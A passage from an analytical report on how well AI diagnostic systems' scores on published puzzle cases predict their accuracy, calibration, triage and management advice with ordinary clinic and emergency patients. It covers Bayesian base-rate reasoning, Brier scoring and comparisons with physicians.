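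On the other hand, AMIE had less information than a model reading a case record. It had to obtain the history itself, and it could not examine the patient, order a test or see the full medical record. The seven models in Ravenda and colleagues' study lost between 25 and 37 points when they had to request the findings in puzzle cases. AMIE's results suggest that this requirement is less of a problem with ordinary complaints, for which the standard questions may be enough. A firmer conclusion would require giving the same model each patient's full record and comparing the two scores.

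### The lead over doctors

MAI-DxO outscored generalist physicians by 47 points on the puzzles, 83.2% to 36.1%, and by 34 points on the emergency cases, 80.3% to 46.8%. About four-fifths of the drop in its lead came from the physicians scoring higher, as expected when generalists are given more ordinary cases. The unreliable answer key for the emergency cases may account for some of the rest. If 15% of its answers are wrong and neither MAI-DxO nor the physicians ever gave those wrong answers, the true scores would be about 94% and 55%, a lead of 39 points.

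The puzzle results correctly predicted whether the system or the doctors would score higher, but overstated the gap. The comparison is a fair test of the cases, because the system and the doctors faced the same format in both sets, but a less fair test of doctors, whose scores depend heavily on the conditions they work under. In Nori and colleagues' 2025 version of the study, physicians had no outside help and averaged 20% on the puzzles. In the 2026 version, physicians could use reference materials and scored 36%. If the materials explain that rise, they made more difference than switching from puzzles to emergency patients did.

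Even with reference materials, the doctors misdiagnosed more than half of the emergency patients. Hospital care is probably more accurate than that. The reference diagnoses came from the hospital's records, and the reviewing clinicians accepted 58 of the 71, or 82%, which gives a rough estimate of the hospital's accuracy. By that measure, the hospital did about as well as MAI-DxO and far better than doctors working alone through a gatekeeper.

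The hospital had large advantages, including several days, a team and a patient to examine. The reviewers could also see the recorded diagnosis, which probably made them more likely to agree with it, and some of the 13 errors may have been coding mistakes. These figures are too rough to show that MAI-DxO matches a hospital, but they make it unlikely that it would improve on a hospital's existing care by anything like 34 points.

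In the o1 study, the doctors' task was closer to their usual work, since they read real notes and could list several possible diagnoses. At triage, o1 correctly diagnosed 67.1% of the 76 patients, nine more patients than the better physician, who scored 55.3%. The other physician scored 50%. By admission, according to the preprint, o1's lead over the same physician had shrunk to three patients out of 79 (79.7% against 75.9%), and the other physician scored 68.4%.

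The grading seems to have been fair. Two other physicians graded the lists without knowing who had written them, and for about 84% of the lists they said they could not tell whether the author was a human or a machine. The main weakness is that o1 was compared with only two physicians. Their scores differed by 6 to 10 points depending on the stage, about as much as o1's differed from the better physician's, so a third physician might have beaten o1 at admission or scored well below it.

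Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues did not test doctors on the 143 puzzles. The closest comparison is with the 20 internists who could search the internet, who included the right diagnosis among ten suggestions in 45% of NEJM cases. o1-preview's 78.3% implies a lead of about 33 points on puzzles, although the cases were not the same. Its lead in the emergency department was much smaller at every stage.

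In the emergency department, o1's lead over doctors was largest when the least information was available and shrank as more came in, probably because the later results made many of the diagnoses clear to everyone. On the puzzles, o3's lead over GPT-4o had instead grown as the case went on. The cases in case conferences remain difficult even after doctors have gathered most of the findings, so they preserve a lead that would disappear in most patients as their test results came back.

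For clinic patients, three evaluators who did not know the source of each list found AMIE's lists of diagnoses similar in quality to those of the primary care clinicians (p = 0.6, so a difference of the observed size would often occur by chance). Anyone judging by puzzle scores would have expected AMIE to do clearly better, because general doctors do much worse than current models on case conferences.

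The clinicians had an advantage, though, because they could examine the patient, consult the record and read AMIE's report. Finding no difference therefore doesn't mean that AMIE and an unaided doctor are equally good when they have the same information. Most of the complaints may also have been simple enough for both to produce a good list, in which case the evaluators would have seen little difference in quality.

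In all three studies, the AI's lead was smaller among ordinary patients than puzzle scores would suggest. The two studies with emergency patients still found a lead when everyone worked from text. The third, which let clinicians work normally, found none, but its patients were also the least ill, so it is impossible to separate the effect of the patients from that of how the clinicians worked.

### Whether the better puzzle solver is the better diagnostician

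In Microsoft's figures, MAI-DxO's main result on the puzzles was 83.2%, 11 points above GPT-5.5 working alone with a short prompt. On the emergency cases, GPT-5.5 alone scored about 85%, some five points above MAI-DxO. With 325 cases, a five-point difference could be chance, so GPT-5.5 may not really have been better. But MAI-DxO is very unlikely to have had a lead of even a few points on the emergency cases, let alone 11.

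The main result was probably for MAI-DxO running on GPT-5, since it raised GPT-5's puzzle score of 78.9% by about four points, according to press accounts. If so, the ranking of the two models alone may also have reversed. GPT-5 alone beat GPT-5.5 alone on the puzzles, 78.9% to 72%. On the emergency cases, GPT-5.5 alone scored 85%, and GPT-5 alone would have scored around 80%, because MAI-DxO made little difference to it there. This second reversal is less certain than the first because the emergency score for GPT-5 alone is an estimate.

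Adding MAI-DxO to GPT-5.5 raised the model's puzzle score by about 15 points but did not noticeably raise its emergency score. Someone who saw only the puzzle scores would have overestimated how much MAI-DxO helped with emergency cases.

In the 2025 version that Nori and colleagues describe, MAI-DxO makes one language model play five doctors in turn. The first keeps a list of the three most likely diagnoses, with probabilities, and updates it after each finding. The second picks up to three tests that would best distinguish between them. The third argues against the leading diagnosis and proposes tests that could disprove it. The fourth objects to expensive tests that are unlikely to help, and the fifth checks the others' work for consistency. They then agree whether to ask a question, order tests or give a diagnosis.

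This arrangement adds no medical knowledge, so GPT-5.5 must already have had most of the knowledge it needed to solve the extra 15% of puzzles. It probably scored low when working alone because of how it searched for information or when it stopped. The older o3 scored 79% alone in 2025, which also suggests that a lack of knowledge had little to do with GPT-5.5's 72%.

The five doctors may not have helped with emergency patients for two reasons. First, arguing against the obvious diagnosis is most useful when that diagnosis is wrong. Editors look for such cases, but the obvious diagnosis is more often right for patients arriving at an emergency department. Second, there may have been no room for improvement. If errors in the answer key limit a perfect system to about 85%, GPT-5.5 had already reached that limit by itself. Microsoft's researchers similarly say that gains shrink as models approach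 the highest possible accuracy.

The correct explanation matters to a buyer because the puzzle ranking is wrong for emergency patients if a devil's advocate is less useful in emergency cases, but may still be right if the answer key obscures the difference. Having clinicians review the rest of the 325 reference diagnoses and then marking the answers again would help show which explanation is correct.

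Larger differences between models on puzzle cases may carry over better to ordinary patients. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller and cheaper model, scored 46.4% alone on the puzzles and almost 69% with MAI-DxO, still below GPT-5 working alone. The press accounts include no emergency scores for it, but it is unlikely to match GPT-5.5 there. In the o1 study, the newer models did better on both kinds of case. On the 70 shared puzzles, o1-preview beat GPT-4 by 16 points, and o1 did at least as well as GPT-4o at every stage of emergency care.

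The larger the gap between two systems' puzzle scores, the more reliably it predicts which will be more accurate in the clinic. Suppose that a system's clinical accuracy equals its puzzle score plus a constant shared by all systems, plus a deviation specific to each system, with a standard deviation of five points. A system that leads another by 20 points on puzzles will then almost always be more accurate in the clinic, but one that leads by three points will be more accurate only about two times in three. If the standard deviation is ten points, these figures fall to about 92% and 58%.

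The swing of about 16 points between MAI-DxO and GPT-5.5 alone suggests that deviations can be larger than five points, even after allowing for chance. The earlier studies that ranked models on two sets of cases are consistent with this. The rank correlation was 0.79 in Ravenda and colleagues' study, which included some much weaker models, but only 0.19 in Zhao and colleagues' study. Hospitals usually choose among a few leading systems with similar puzzle scores, and puzzle rankings are least reliable for such systems.

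Models can rank differently on the same patients depending on how much of the record they receive. *Critical Care–Specific vs General-Purpose Large Language Models in Emergency Intensive Care Unit* compares four models on the records of seriously ill patients at one hospital. With the first 24 hours of data, DeepSeek V3.1 and Qiyuan 3.0.1, a model built for critical care, each gave a correct first diagnosis for 68.5% of patients, compared with 64.7% for GPT-5.1 and 58.2% for Qwen3-32B. With the complete record of the hospital stay, DeepSeek dropped to third, behind GPT-5.1, so no single ranking from puzzle cases could have matched both orders.

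All four models also scored lower with the complete record, by 4 to 11 points, although each drop could be due to chance. This differs from o1's results in the emergency department and from the puzzles, where o3's accuracy rose steeply as it saw more of the case. One reason may be that these patients had several conditions at once. With the complete record, typically two of a model's three leading diagnoses were correct. A patient in intensive care might have pneumonia, sepsis and kidney failure, and a longer record contains more complications that a model could reasonably put first. Top-1 accuracy suits a case conference, which has one answer, but for patients like these it partly measures whether the model chose the same main problem as the hospital.

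Testing whether puzzle scores predict how systems rank in practice would require running ten or more systems with known puzzle scores on the same few hundred consecutive patients, including those who went home. Microsoft is planning a study of only one system, MAI-DxO, at Beth Israel Deaconess. Patients who agree will receive its recommendations alongside their normal care, from triage to the discharge decision, and researchers will compare those recommendations with the doctors' decisions. If the study includes patients with minor illnesses, it could show how accurate MAI-DxO is on people missing from the emergency cases, and whether it still outperforms doctors when they work in their usual way. It could not show whether a system with a lower puzzle score would have done better.

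## What a puzzle score says about reasoning with base rates

These comparisons score a diagnosis as right or wrong. A doctor deciding whether to order a biopsy or start a toxic drug also needs to know how likely the diagnosis is. That depends partly on the condition's base rate, which is how common it is among similar patients before anyone considers their individual findings. Rare diseases make up a far larger share of published case records than of routine practice, so probability estimates that are accurate for published cases can be badly wrong in a clinic.

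### The same finding in two settings

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a disease after a new finding, and it is simplest when written with odds. Odds of 3 to 1 in favour of a diagnosis mean a probability of 75%. The rule is:

odds after the finding = odds before the finding × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times likelier the finding is under one diagnosis than under the other.

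Suppose only two diseases, one rare and one common, could explain a patient's illness. A certain rash appears in 50% of patients with the rare disease and 5% of patients with the common one, so its likelihood ratio is 10 in favor of the rare disease. In puzzles, the two diseases might be equally frequent. Niebyl (1967), in *An analysis of diagnostic reasoning in clinico-pathological conferences*, observed that the discussant cannot rely on probability alone, since uncommon disorders may appear as often as common ones. If a puzzle set has 100 patients with each disease, 50 with the rare disease and five with the common one have the rash, so the odds are 10 to 1 that a patient with the rash has the rare disease.

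In a clinic where the common disease is 100 times as frequent, there are 10,000 patients with the common disease for every 100 with the rare one. The rash appears in 500 of the first group and 50 of the second, so the odds are 10 to 1 against the rare disease when a patient has the rash. A system that answers "rare" whenever it sees the rash is correct for about 91% of patients with the rash in the puzzle set and 9% in the clinic. Reweighting its accuracy by case mix would predict that fall. By Bayes' rule, the best answer to the same findings is also different in the clinic, so a good system should change its answer.

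How much the base rate matters depends on how strong the evidence is. The table shows the probability of the rare disease after the rash and after a finding that is 1,000 times more likely if the patient has the rare disease, such as a nearly conclusive blood test result.

| Frequency of the common disease relative to the rare one | After the rash | After the blood test |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 91% | 99.9% |
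| 10 times | 50% | 99% |
| 100 times | 9% | 91% |
| 1,000 times | 1% | 50% |

With the blood test, "rare" is still the best answer in the clinic. Case records tend to contain several telling findings, which together can outweigh even a very low base rate. A patient at a first visit usually has only weak findings, so a mistaken base rate does the most harm at that visit.

### Scoring a probability

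Suppose two systems put Q fever endocarditis first for the sheep farmer, one at 95% probability and the other at 40%. Both get full marks on the measures researchers usually apply to puzzle cases. Yet the farmer's doctor might start treatment after the first answer and order more tests after the second. Researchers can tell which system's probabilities are reliable only by checking them against the diagnoses of many patients. If the first system is well calibrated, about 95 of every 100 diagnoses it rates at 95% will be correct.

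Top-10 accuracy also does not penalize false alarms. A system could give each of ten mutually exclusive diseases a 60% chance, for an impossible total of 600%, and still get full marks if one of them is right. Microsoft's benchmark likewise does not score the probabilities that MAI-DxO tracks as it works.

The Brier score does take the probabilities into account. It squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, then averages the results over all patients. Lower scores are better. If the farmer has Q fever, the 95% estimate scores 0.0025 and the 40% estimate scores 0.36. If he doesn't, they score 0.90 and 0.16, so the more confident system gets a much larger penalty for being wrong. Adding up the squared errors over the whole list also penalizes a system for giving high probabilities to wrong diagnoses. The list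 with ten estimates of 60% scores 3.40, against 0.18 for one that gives the right disease 60% and divides the other 40% equally among the nine wrong ones.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability it holds. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses squared error for this reason in one of its tests of diagnostic probabilities. Among the clinic patients with the rash, a system that states the correct 9% for the rare disease has an average score of 0.083. Exaggerating to 50% would worsen its score to 0.25, and rounding down to zero would worsen it to 0.091.

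The next table shows how four systems score under both kinds of marking. All four see only patients with the rash, and all four name the rare disease on every puzzle.

| Probability stated for the rare disease | Top-1, puzzles | Brier, puzzles | Top-1, clinic | Brier, clinic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 100% | 91% | 0.091 | 9% | 0.909 |
| Always 91% | 91% | 0.083 | 9% | 0.752 |
| Always 60% | 91% | 0.178 | 9% | 0.342 |
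| 91% on puzzles, 9% in the clinic | 91% | 0.083 | 91% | 0.083 |

All four systems have the same top-1 accuracy on the puzzles. The Brier score identifies the system that is much too cautious on puzzles and ranks the overconfident one slightly behind the best. But it cannot distinguish the system that always states 91% from the one that adjusts to the clinic, because they give identical answers to the puzzles. Adding a proper scoring rule to a puzzle benchmark would therefore measure calibration among puzzles, but measuring calibration in a clinic requires clinic patients.

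Researchers have begun to score models' probabilities on real patients. *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* tested a language model on intensive care patients with bleeding around the brain from an aneurysm. The model estimated each patient's risk of a later loss of blood supply to the brain. Its Brier scores, where lower is better, ranged from 0.183 to 0.189 across three stages. The study's other figures imply that about 30% of the patients had the complication, so stating 30% for every patient would have scored 0.21, while always stating 50% would have scored 0.25. The model's estimates were therefore only a little more informative than the base rate, and by the third stage they were also too high on average.

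### How doctors handle probabilities

In 1982, David Eddy and Charles Clanton studied 50 case conferences published in NEJM to learn how experts solve them. They argued that people are so bad at manipulating probabilities in their heads that Bayes' rule is almost impossible to use in routine diagnosis. Physicians instead compare patterns, which they do well. By this account, an expert groups the findings into patterns, picks one key finding as a "pivot", lists its possible causes, prunes the list, selects a diagnosis and checks it against the case.

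For the farmer, the pivot might be a new heart murmur with months of fever. The expert would list the infections, cancers and immune diseases that can cause it, cross out those that don't fit, and settle on Q fever because of the sheep and the negative cultures. Base rates can influence which causes the expert lists and crosses out, but none of the six steps requires estimating them. Comparing a patient with the typical picture of each disease mostly shows how well the findings fit that disease, which corresponds to the likelihood ratio. This is often enough in a conference, because the editors have chosen cases in a way that removes much of the difference in frequency between rare and common diseases.

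The discussants also know things about the case that a doctor doesn't know at a first visit. Niebyl points out that they know the patient died or had an operation, which nearly rules out most illnesses that get better by themselves.

Eddy and Clanton believed that doctors reason in much the same way in practice. If they are right, doctors should make mistakes when base rates matter and patterns mislead, as they do in screening. The likelihood ratio of a positive result is the test's sensitivity divided by the share of healthy people who test positive. *Knowing Less After a Diagnostic Test* (2026) describes Fagan's nomogram, a printed chart that lets clinicians skip the arithmetic by drawing a line from the probability before the test through the likelihood ratio to the probability after it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives the standard example. A mammogram with 80% sensitivity and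 90% specificity has a likelihood ratio of 80 ÷ 10 = 8. If 1% of the women screened have breast cancer, a positive result raises the odds of cancer from 1:99 to 8:99, a probability of about 7%.

*Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* (Morgan, Pineles and colleagues, 2021) found that practitioners often greatly overestimate the probability of disease. The study surveyed 553 US doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, just over half of them doctors still in training, about four primary care situations. Participants estimated the probability of disease before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. An expert panel worked out reference ranges from published research.

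The median estimates were too high in all four situations. For a 45-year-old woman with no symptoms or risk factors, the practitioners put the chance of breast cancer at 5% before a mammogram and 50% after a positive one. The evidence supports 0.2% to 0.3% before and 3% to 9% after.

Morgan and colleagues also calculated the likelihood ratio that each person had implicitly used, by dividing the person's odds after the test by their odds before it. For a positive urine culture, the median ratio was 9.0, which matches the evidence, so most of the error came from the starting estimate. For a positive exercise stress test, which is used to detect poor blood supply to the heart, the median was 21, but the evidence supports 2 to 2.7. For a negative mammogram, the median was 1.0, meaning that the typical participant did not lower the estimate.

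A fifth question gave all the numbers needed to calculate the answer. One person in 1,000 has a disease, and a test detects every case but is also positive in 5% of healthy people. Of 1,000 people tested, one has the disease and about 50 others test positive, so someone who tests positive has about a 2% chance of having the disease. The median answer was 95%.

Morgan and colleagues suggest that many practitioners don't think in probabilities, and some may make good decisions without being able to put a number on their reasons. But the participants' estimates often matched what they said they would do. One patient was a 65-year-old man with foul-smelling urine but no pain or difficulty urinating, whose real chance of a urinary infection was at most 1%. After a positive culture, 71% of participants would have prescribed antibiotics. Doing better than doctors at estimating probabilities is therefore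 much easier than being well calibrated.

### Models on the same questions

Rodman, Buckley and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses*, put the same five questions to GPT-4, 100 times each. Its median answer to the arithmetic question was the correct 2%. Its estimates before testing and after negative results had smaller average errors than the clinicians' in every case where the survey asked for them. But it put the chance of infection in the man with foul-smelling urine at 26% before the culture and 90% after a positive one. Rodman and colleagues think GPT-4 accepted the question's description of the case as a possible urinary infection, whereas some clinicians recognised that the man only had harmless bacteria in his urine. GPT-4 could apply Bayes' rule when given the base rate, but it did not supply the right base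 rate for this case.

Brodeur and colleagues later gave the questions to o1-preview, which had scored 16 points higher than GPT-4 on the 70 puzzles given to both. The table compares the median estimates.

| | Evidence | Clinicians | GPT-4 | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, before chest X-ray | 25–42% | 80% | 72% | 70% |
| Pneumonia, after positive X-ray | 46–65% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
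| Breast cancer, before mammogram | 0.2–0.3% | 5% | 1.4% | 0.3% |
| Breast cancer, after positive mammogram | 3–9% | 50% | 8% | 3% |
| Poor blood supply to the heart, before stress test | 1–4.4% | 10% | 2.5% | 5% |
| Poor blood supply to the heart, after positive stress test | 2–11% | 70% | 69% | 11% |
| Urinary infection, before culture | 0–1% | 20% | 26% | 15% |
| Urinary infection, after positive culture | 0–8% | 80% | 90% | 90% |

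Brodeur and colleagues describe the two models as similar on these questions, apart from the stress test. This description slightly understates o1-preview's performance. Including the estimates after negative results, o1-preview had a smaller average error than GPT-4 on ten of the 12 estimates, though usually by little. Its error averaged about 16 percentage points over the 12, compared with 23 for GPT-4 and 31 for the clinicians. More than half of its advantage over GPT-4 came from the single estimate after a positive stress test.

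o1-preview improved on GPT-4 in interpreting a positive stress test. Going by the medians, its implied likelihood ratio was about 2.3, which is within the range that the evidence supports, while GPT-4's was about 86. On the urine culture, though, o1-preview started at 15% when the correct answer was at most 1%, and then multiplied the odds by about 51 when the evidence supports 9. Starting from 15%, the correct ratio would have given about 61%, not 90%.

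The better puzzle solver estimated probabilities more accurately overall, but it repeated some of the older model's largest errors. Four situations are too few to show how closely puzzle solving and probability estimation are related. All four involve familiar conditions, so they test whether a model overestimates the probability of disease in general, not whether it overestimates rare diseases relative to common ones.

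### Newer models

More recent work has tested whether models' stated confidence matches their accuracy. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) had six models answer 2,000 medical exam questions and rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. They grouped the answers by confidence and measured the average gap between the stated confidence and the share that were correct. GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, 91.1%, and a gap of 6.3 points. Gemini 2.5 had the second-highest accuracy, 90.4%, but the second-largest gap, 9.4 points, because it was overconfident. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the smallest gap, 6.0 points, with an accuracy of 88.6%.

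Accuracy and calibration were related among these models, but not closely enough for a buyer to infer one from the other. Good calibration on exam questions also may not carry over to patients. A model that gives every answer 90% confidence and is right on 90% of exam questions is well calibrated on the exam, but with the same stated confidence it would be overconfident on any group of patients for whom it is right less often.

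Yamin and colleagues tested whether a model's stated probabilities match its decisions. They gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout information about patients from four sources: heart recordings, diabetes records, and two expert-built simulations of feverish and crying children. The model stated the probability that a patient had a given condition in one conversation, and made a diagnosis or declined to in a separate one. If the stated probability reflected everything the model had inferred about the patient, also knowing its decision would not help predict the true diagnosis.

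For every model and every source, adding the model's decision to its stated probability improved predictions of the patient's true condition. Measured by squared error, the improvement was about 15% for Llama and about 5% or 6% for the two stronger models, GPT-5 and DeepSeek. The improvement for the stronger models was small enough that their stated probabilities were a fair guide to their decisions.

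The probabilities were less consistent with one another. If a model gives a patient of unknown age a 10% chance of heart disease, it cannot consistently give the same patient 15% if under 50 and 30% if older, because the overall figure has to be an average of the two. Most of the models broke this rule by clearly more than a simple statistical model trained on the data did, and no model was best throughout. The rule matters for base rates because a base rate is the same kind of average, taken over all the patients in a clinic. If a model's answers for individual patients don't average out to its answer for the group, no single base rate can explain them.

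None of these tests shows where a model's base rates come from, but the text it trained on is the obvious source. *Counting Clues* (2025) describes a program that ranks diagnoses by how often each one appears alongside the patient's findings in large collections of text. On diagnostic questions in the style of the US licensing exam, the program did nearly as well as a language model. Answering such questions correctly evidently does not require elaborate reasoning about probability. Mentions in text are also a poor measure of how common a disease is, because doctors publish far more about each case of a rare disease than about each cold.

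A user cannot avoid the problem by reading the probabilities that a model computes as it chooses each word. *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* distinguishes these word probabilities from the probability that a patient has a disease. They measure how likely the text is to continue with a word such as "pneumonia", which can depend on how the sentence began as well as on the patient.

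One recent result suggests that training text biases models toward common diseases, although the opposite might be expected. *MoBayes* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 as a doctor questioning simulated patients. The cases covered 49 diseases, grouped as common, intermediate or rare. The model did much worse on the rare ones, which the paper attributes to common diseases appearing more often in medical text. A separate program that applied Bayes' rule without accounting for how common each disease was did about equally well on all three groups.

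This is evidence against a general preference for rare answers, at least in that model. It is less clear whether GPT-5.4 was making a mistake. If rare and common diseases were equally frequent among the simulated patients, favouring common diseases would make it less accurate on those patients but more accurate in a clinic.

### A fixed bias or a sensible adjustment

A defender of puzzle scores can reply that favouring rare diseases is correct on puzzles. In the worked example, the best possible system answers "rare" on puzzles and "common" in the clinic. A model that recognises a case conference from its style, or from a prompt that names the journal, would be right to raise its odds for unusual diseases, as a doctor invited to the conference does. Its puzzle answers would then be no evidence of what it would do in a clinic.

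Tests on ordinary patients support part of this reply. MAI-DxO was almost as accurate on admitted emergency patients as on puzzles, which would be very unlikely if it had a strong fixed preference for rare diseases. But the researchers scored the diseases it named, not the probabilities it assigned. A milder bias could leave most of a system's top answers unchanged and still make it give a rare cancer a 10% probability when the true figure is 0.5%.

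Models respond to a patient's location. *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (2026) reports that a model recommended the emergency room in 30% of its answers to an English description of symptoms, but in 6.7% when the same description placed the patient in Tokyo. Adding a US location to versions in other languages raised the share by 47 to 77 percentage points. But the model seemed to be following each country's customs about where to seek care, so these results provide little evidence about whether it adjusts the probability of disease.

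In *Does Country Matter?*, Munira and Kabir (2026) used records from a community survey in Bangladesh to ask two small open models, Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B, whether each person had chronic kidney disease. They then changed only the country named in the prompt, trying 25 others. Of 65 people with the disease whom both models had classified correctly, Qwen3 identified as few as 50 when the prompt named certain other countries. Mistral's answers changed less. The countries that produced similar answers did not have similar rates of kidney disease or similar health systems, so the models were responding to the country without using that information correctly.

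Larger models may do better. The study kept only people whom both models had classified correctly with Bangladesh in the prompt, so changing the country could reveal new errors but no corrections. The models also answered only yes or no, so the study could not detect changes in probability too small to flip the answer.

A better experiment would give current models the same findings twice, describing the patient once as a case from a journal's case conference and once as one of a clinic's consecutive visitors. Each time, the model would give a probability for each disease on a fixed list. If the ratio of common-disease to rare-disease patients is 100 times higher in the clinic than in the journal, the model's odds for the rare disease should fall by a factor of 100 in every case. An estimate of 91% should become 9%, and an estimate of 99% should become about 50%. A model with a fixed bias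 would give nearly the same estimates under both descriptions.

Some models will probably fall in between, and two further versions would help to explain why. In one, the prompt would state how common each disease is in the clinic. A model that adjusts correctly only when given these figures can do the calculation but lacks the base rates, and a hospital could fix this by supplying its own. In the other, the prompt would omit the setting and present the same findings either as a polished case report or as a hurried clinic note. If the model's estimates change with the writing style, a well-written referral letter could lead it to overestimate the probability of a rare disease.

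The experiment would also need real patients from the clinic whose diagnoses doctors later established, including some who had the rare disease. Otherwise, a model could appear to adjust well by dismissing every rare disease whenever the word "clinic" appeared. Scoring the model's probabilities for these patients with the Brier score would penalise it both for overestimating the chance of a rare disease and for ruling one out in a patient who had it.

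## Naming the disease versus deciding urgency and treatment

A calibrated probability helps a patient only if someone acts on it well. Besides naming the disease, a doctor has to decide how urgently the patient needs care and where (triage), and choose tests, treatment, referral and follow-up (management). A puzzle score measures only how well someone names the disease, so its value as a guide to triage and management depends on how closely that skill correlates with the other two.

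A clinician can get the diagnosis right and the urgency or treatment wrong, or the reverse. A man of 60 who has had crushing chest pain for an hour needs an ambulance whether the cause is a heart attack, a tear in the aorta or a clot in the lung, so whoever answers his call can triage him correctly without knowing which it is. Once he reaches hospital, his treatment depends on the diagnosis, because the blood thinners that help with a heart attack can kill a patient with a torn aorta.

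Telephone nurses triage without a diagnosis. They work through a guideline's questions about the complaint, and the first "yes" determines where the caller should go. *ALLMTS* (2026) describes a system built by the Polish company Vstorm, in which a language model picks the guideline and answers its questions from a short intake note. A fixed rule then gives the recommendation. The system was right in 98% of 50 scenarios, compared with 94.4% for a panel of five nurses. When models gave the recommendation themselves, they chose care that was too urgent in up to half of the scenarios. The company selected the scenarios and tested its own product, so the 98% may overstate the system's accuracy, but the design shows that triage can depend very little on naming a disease.

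A model can also describe a patient's condition correctly and still recommend a dangerous plan. In one of the NOHARM cases assembled by Wu and colleagues, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, a cancer drug, and her doctor asked whether she could have the next dose in two weeks. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both correctly called the reaction severe, which the doctor's question had already stated. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the dose and referring her urgently to an allergist. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised giving the dose more slowly, with protective drugs beforehand, although guidance is to stop the drug after a reaction this severe.

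*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026), the published version of the o1 study, reports o1's accuracy at triage, meaning how often it named the disease from the information available at that stage. The researchers did not ask it which patients should be seen first. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, the computer scientist Gustavo Carneiro objected to a press release that described the result as outperforming doctors in "emergency room decisions". Brodeur and colleagues note that decisions in an emergency department often centre on triage and immediate management rather than on diagnostic accuracy.

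### Acting on an unlikely diagnosis

The best action may be to look for a disease the patient probably doesn't have. Suppose a woman has chest pain after moving furniture, with a 98% chance of a strained muscle and a 2% chance of a heart attack. The table shows the harm from each choice, in units where an unnecessary trip to hospital for tests counts as 1.

| | Strained muscle (98%) | Heart attack (2%) | Average harm |
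|---|---|---|---|
| Send her home | 0 | 500 | 10.0 |
| Test for a heart attack | 1 | 100 | 3.0 |

Testing leads to less than a third as much harm on average as not testing, even though 98 of every 100 such patients don't need the test. The lower figure is 100 rather than zero because a heart attack still causes some harm when doctors catch it.

Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, give the general rule, which dates from 1980. A doctor should act when the probability of disease is above

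threshold = harm ÷ (harm + benefit)

where the harm is what the action does to a patient without the disease, and the benefit is what it does for a patient who has it. Here the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 400), or about 0.25%. The woman's 2% is well above it. A 20-year-old whose chest hurts only when someone presses on a rib might have a chance of one in 5,000, which is below it, so sending everyone for tests is not the safe answer either.

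A system that answers "strained muscle" for every patient like the woman is right 98% of the time, regardless of what it then advises. A puzzle score also gives no credit for ruling out a lethal disease, which a good doctor does several times a day in a clinic.

The o1 study came closest to testing this skill when it used virtual patients written for teaching. For 18 of them, physicians had listed the "cannot-miss" diagnoses, those too dangerous to overlook. From the first information about each patient, o1-preview included a median of 92% of these diagnoses, which was not significantly higher than the results for GPT-4, senior physicians or trainees. But when physicians marked the written reasoning on the same set of patients, o1-preview earned full marks for 78 of 80 answers, GPT-4 for 47 and the senior physicians for 28.

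o1-preview's large lead over GPT-4 in written reasoning did not bring a visible lead in listing the diagnoses that are most dangerous to miss. It may still have been better at spotting them, because eighteen cases are too few to detect a modest improvement and a median of 92% leaves little room for one. In a quarter of the cases, o1-preview left out more than a third of these diagnoses. Listing a dangerous disease is also easier than deciding whether to test for it, since a longer list will include more dangerous diseases.

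Liu and colleagues tested whether language models adjust their decisions to the harm each kind of error would do. They gave four open models, from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, the records of 768 women and asked whether each woman's risk of diabetes was high or low. The prompt also stated how bad a missed case was compared with a false alarm, with ratios from 20 to 1 down to 1 to 20. A model should answer "high" more readily as missed cases become worse relative to false alarms.

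The researchers tried three wordings of the instruction with each model. The answers shifted in the right direction for both kinds of harm in only two of the 12 combinations, which were the two larger models with the original wording. Both models failed when the researchers rephrased the instruction, and one became less likely to answer "high" as a missed case became more harmful.

The researchers could use the models' internal activity to separate women with diabetes from those without about as well as standard statistical methods do. The models evidently had a usable estimate of risk and failed to combine it with the stated costs. However, these were small models from 2024, and they had to answer in a single word without reasoning first. A current model that reasons at length may do much better. The test would be cheap to repeat, and it measures whether a model can combine risk with costs,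 which accuracy on case conferences cannot measure.

### The right disease at the wrong level of urgency

Many people who consult a chatbot want advice about urgency more than a diagnosis. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a poll in which 32% of US adults had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year. Of those, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a professional.

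*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health tool on 60 written cases in January 2026. Each case had 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and sex. The tool had to choose one of four options: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. Its advice was not urgent enough in 52% of responses about clear emergencies and too urgent in 65% of responses about people who could safely stay at home.

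The widely repeated 52% figure comes from 33 of 64 responses about two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). The researchers also tested four classic emergencies (stroke, severe allergic reaction, bacterial meningitis and a torn aorta), and the tool sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 responses. It therefore handled obvious emergencies well and had trouble with patients who were getting worse but did not yet look very ill.

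In the ketoacidosis case, the tool sometimes named the disease correctly but underestimated its urgency. When the prompt described only the symptoms, the tool recommended the emergency department for all 16 versions of the patient. When the prompt added laboratory results that confirmed the disease, the tool recommended that five of the 16 see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead. At least four of those five answers named ketoacidosis. They cited the patient's alertness or normal potassium as reassuring, and warned that the condition could get worse.

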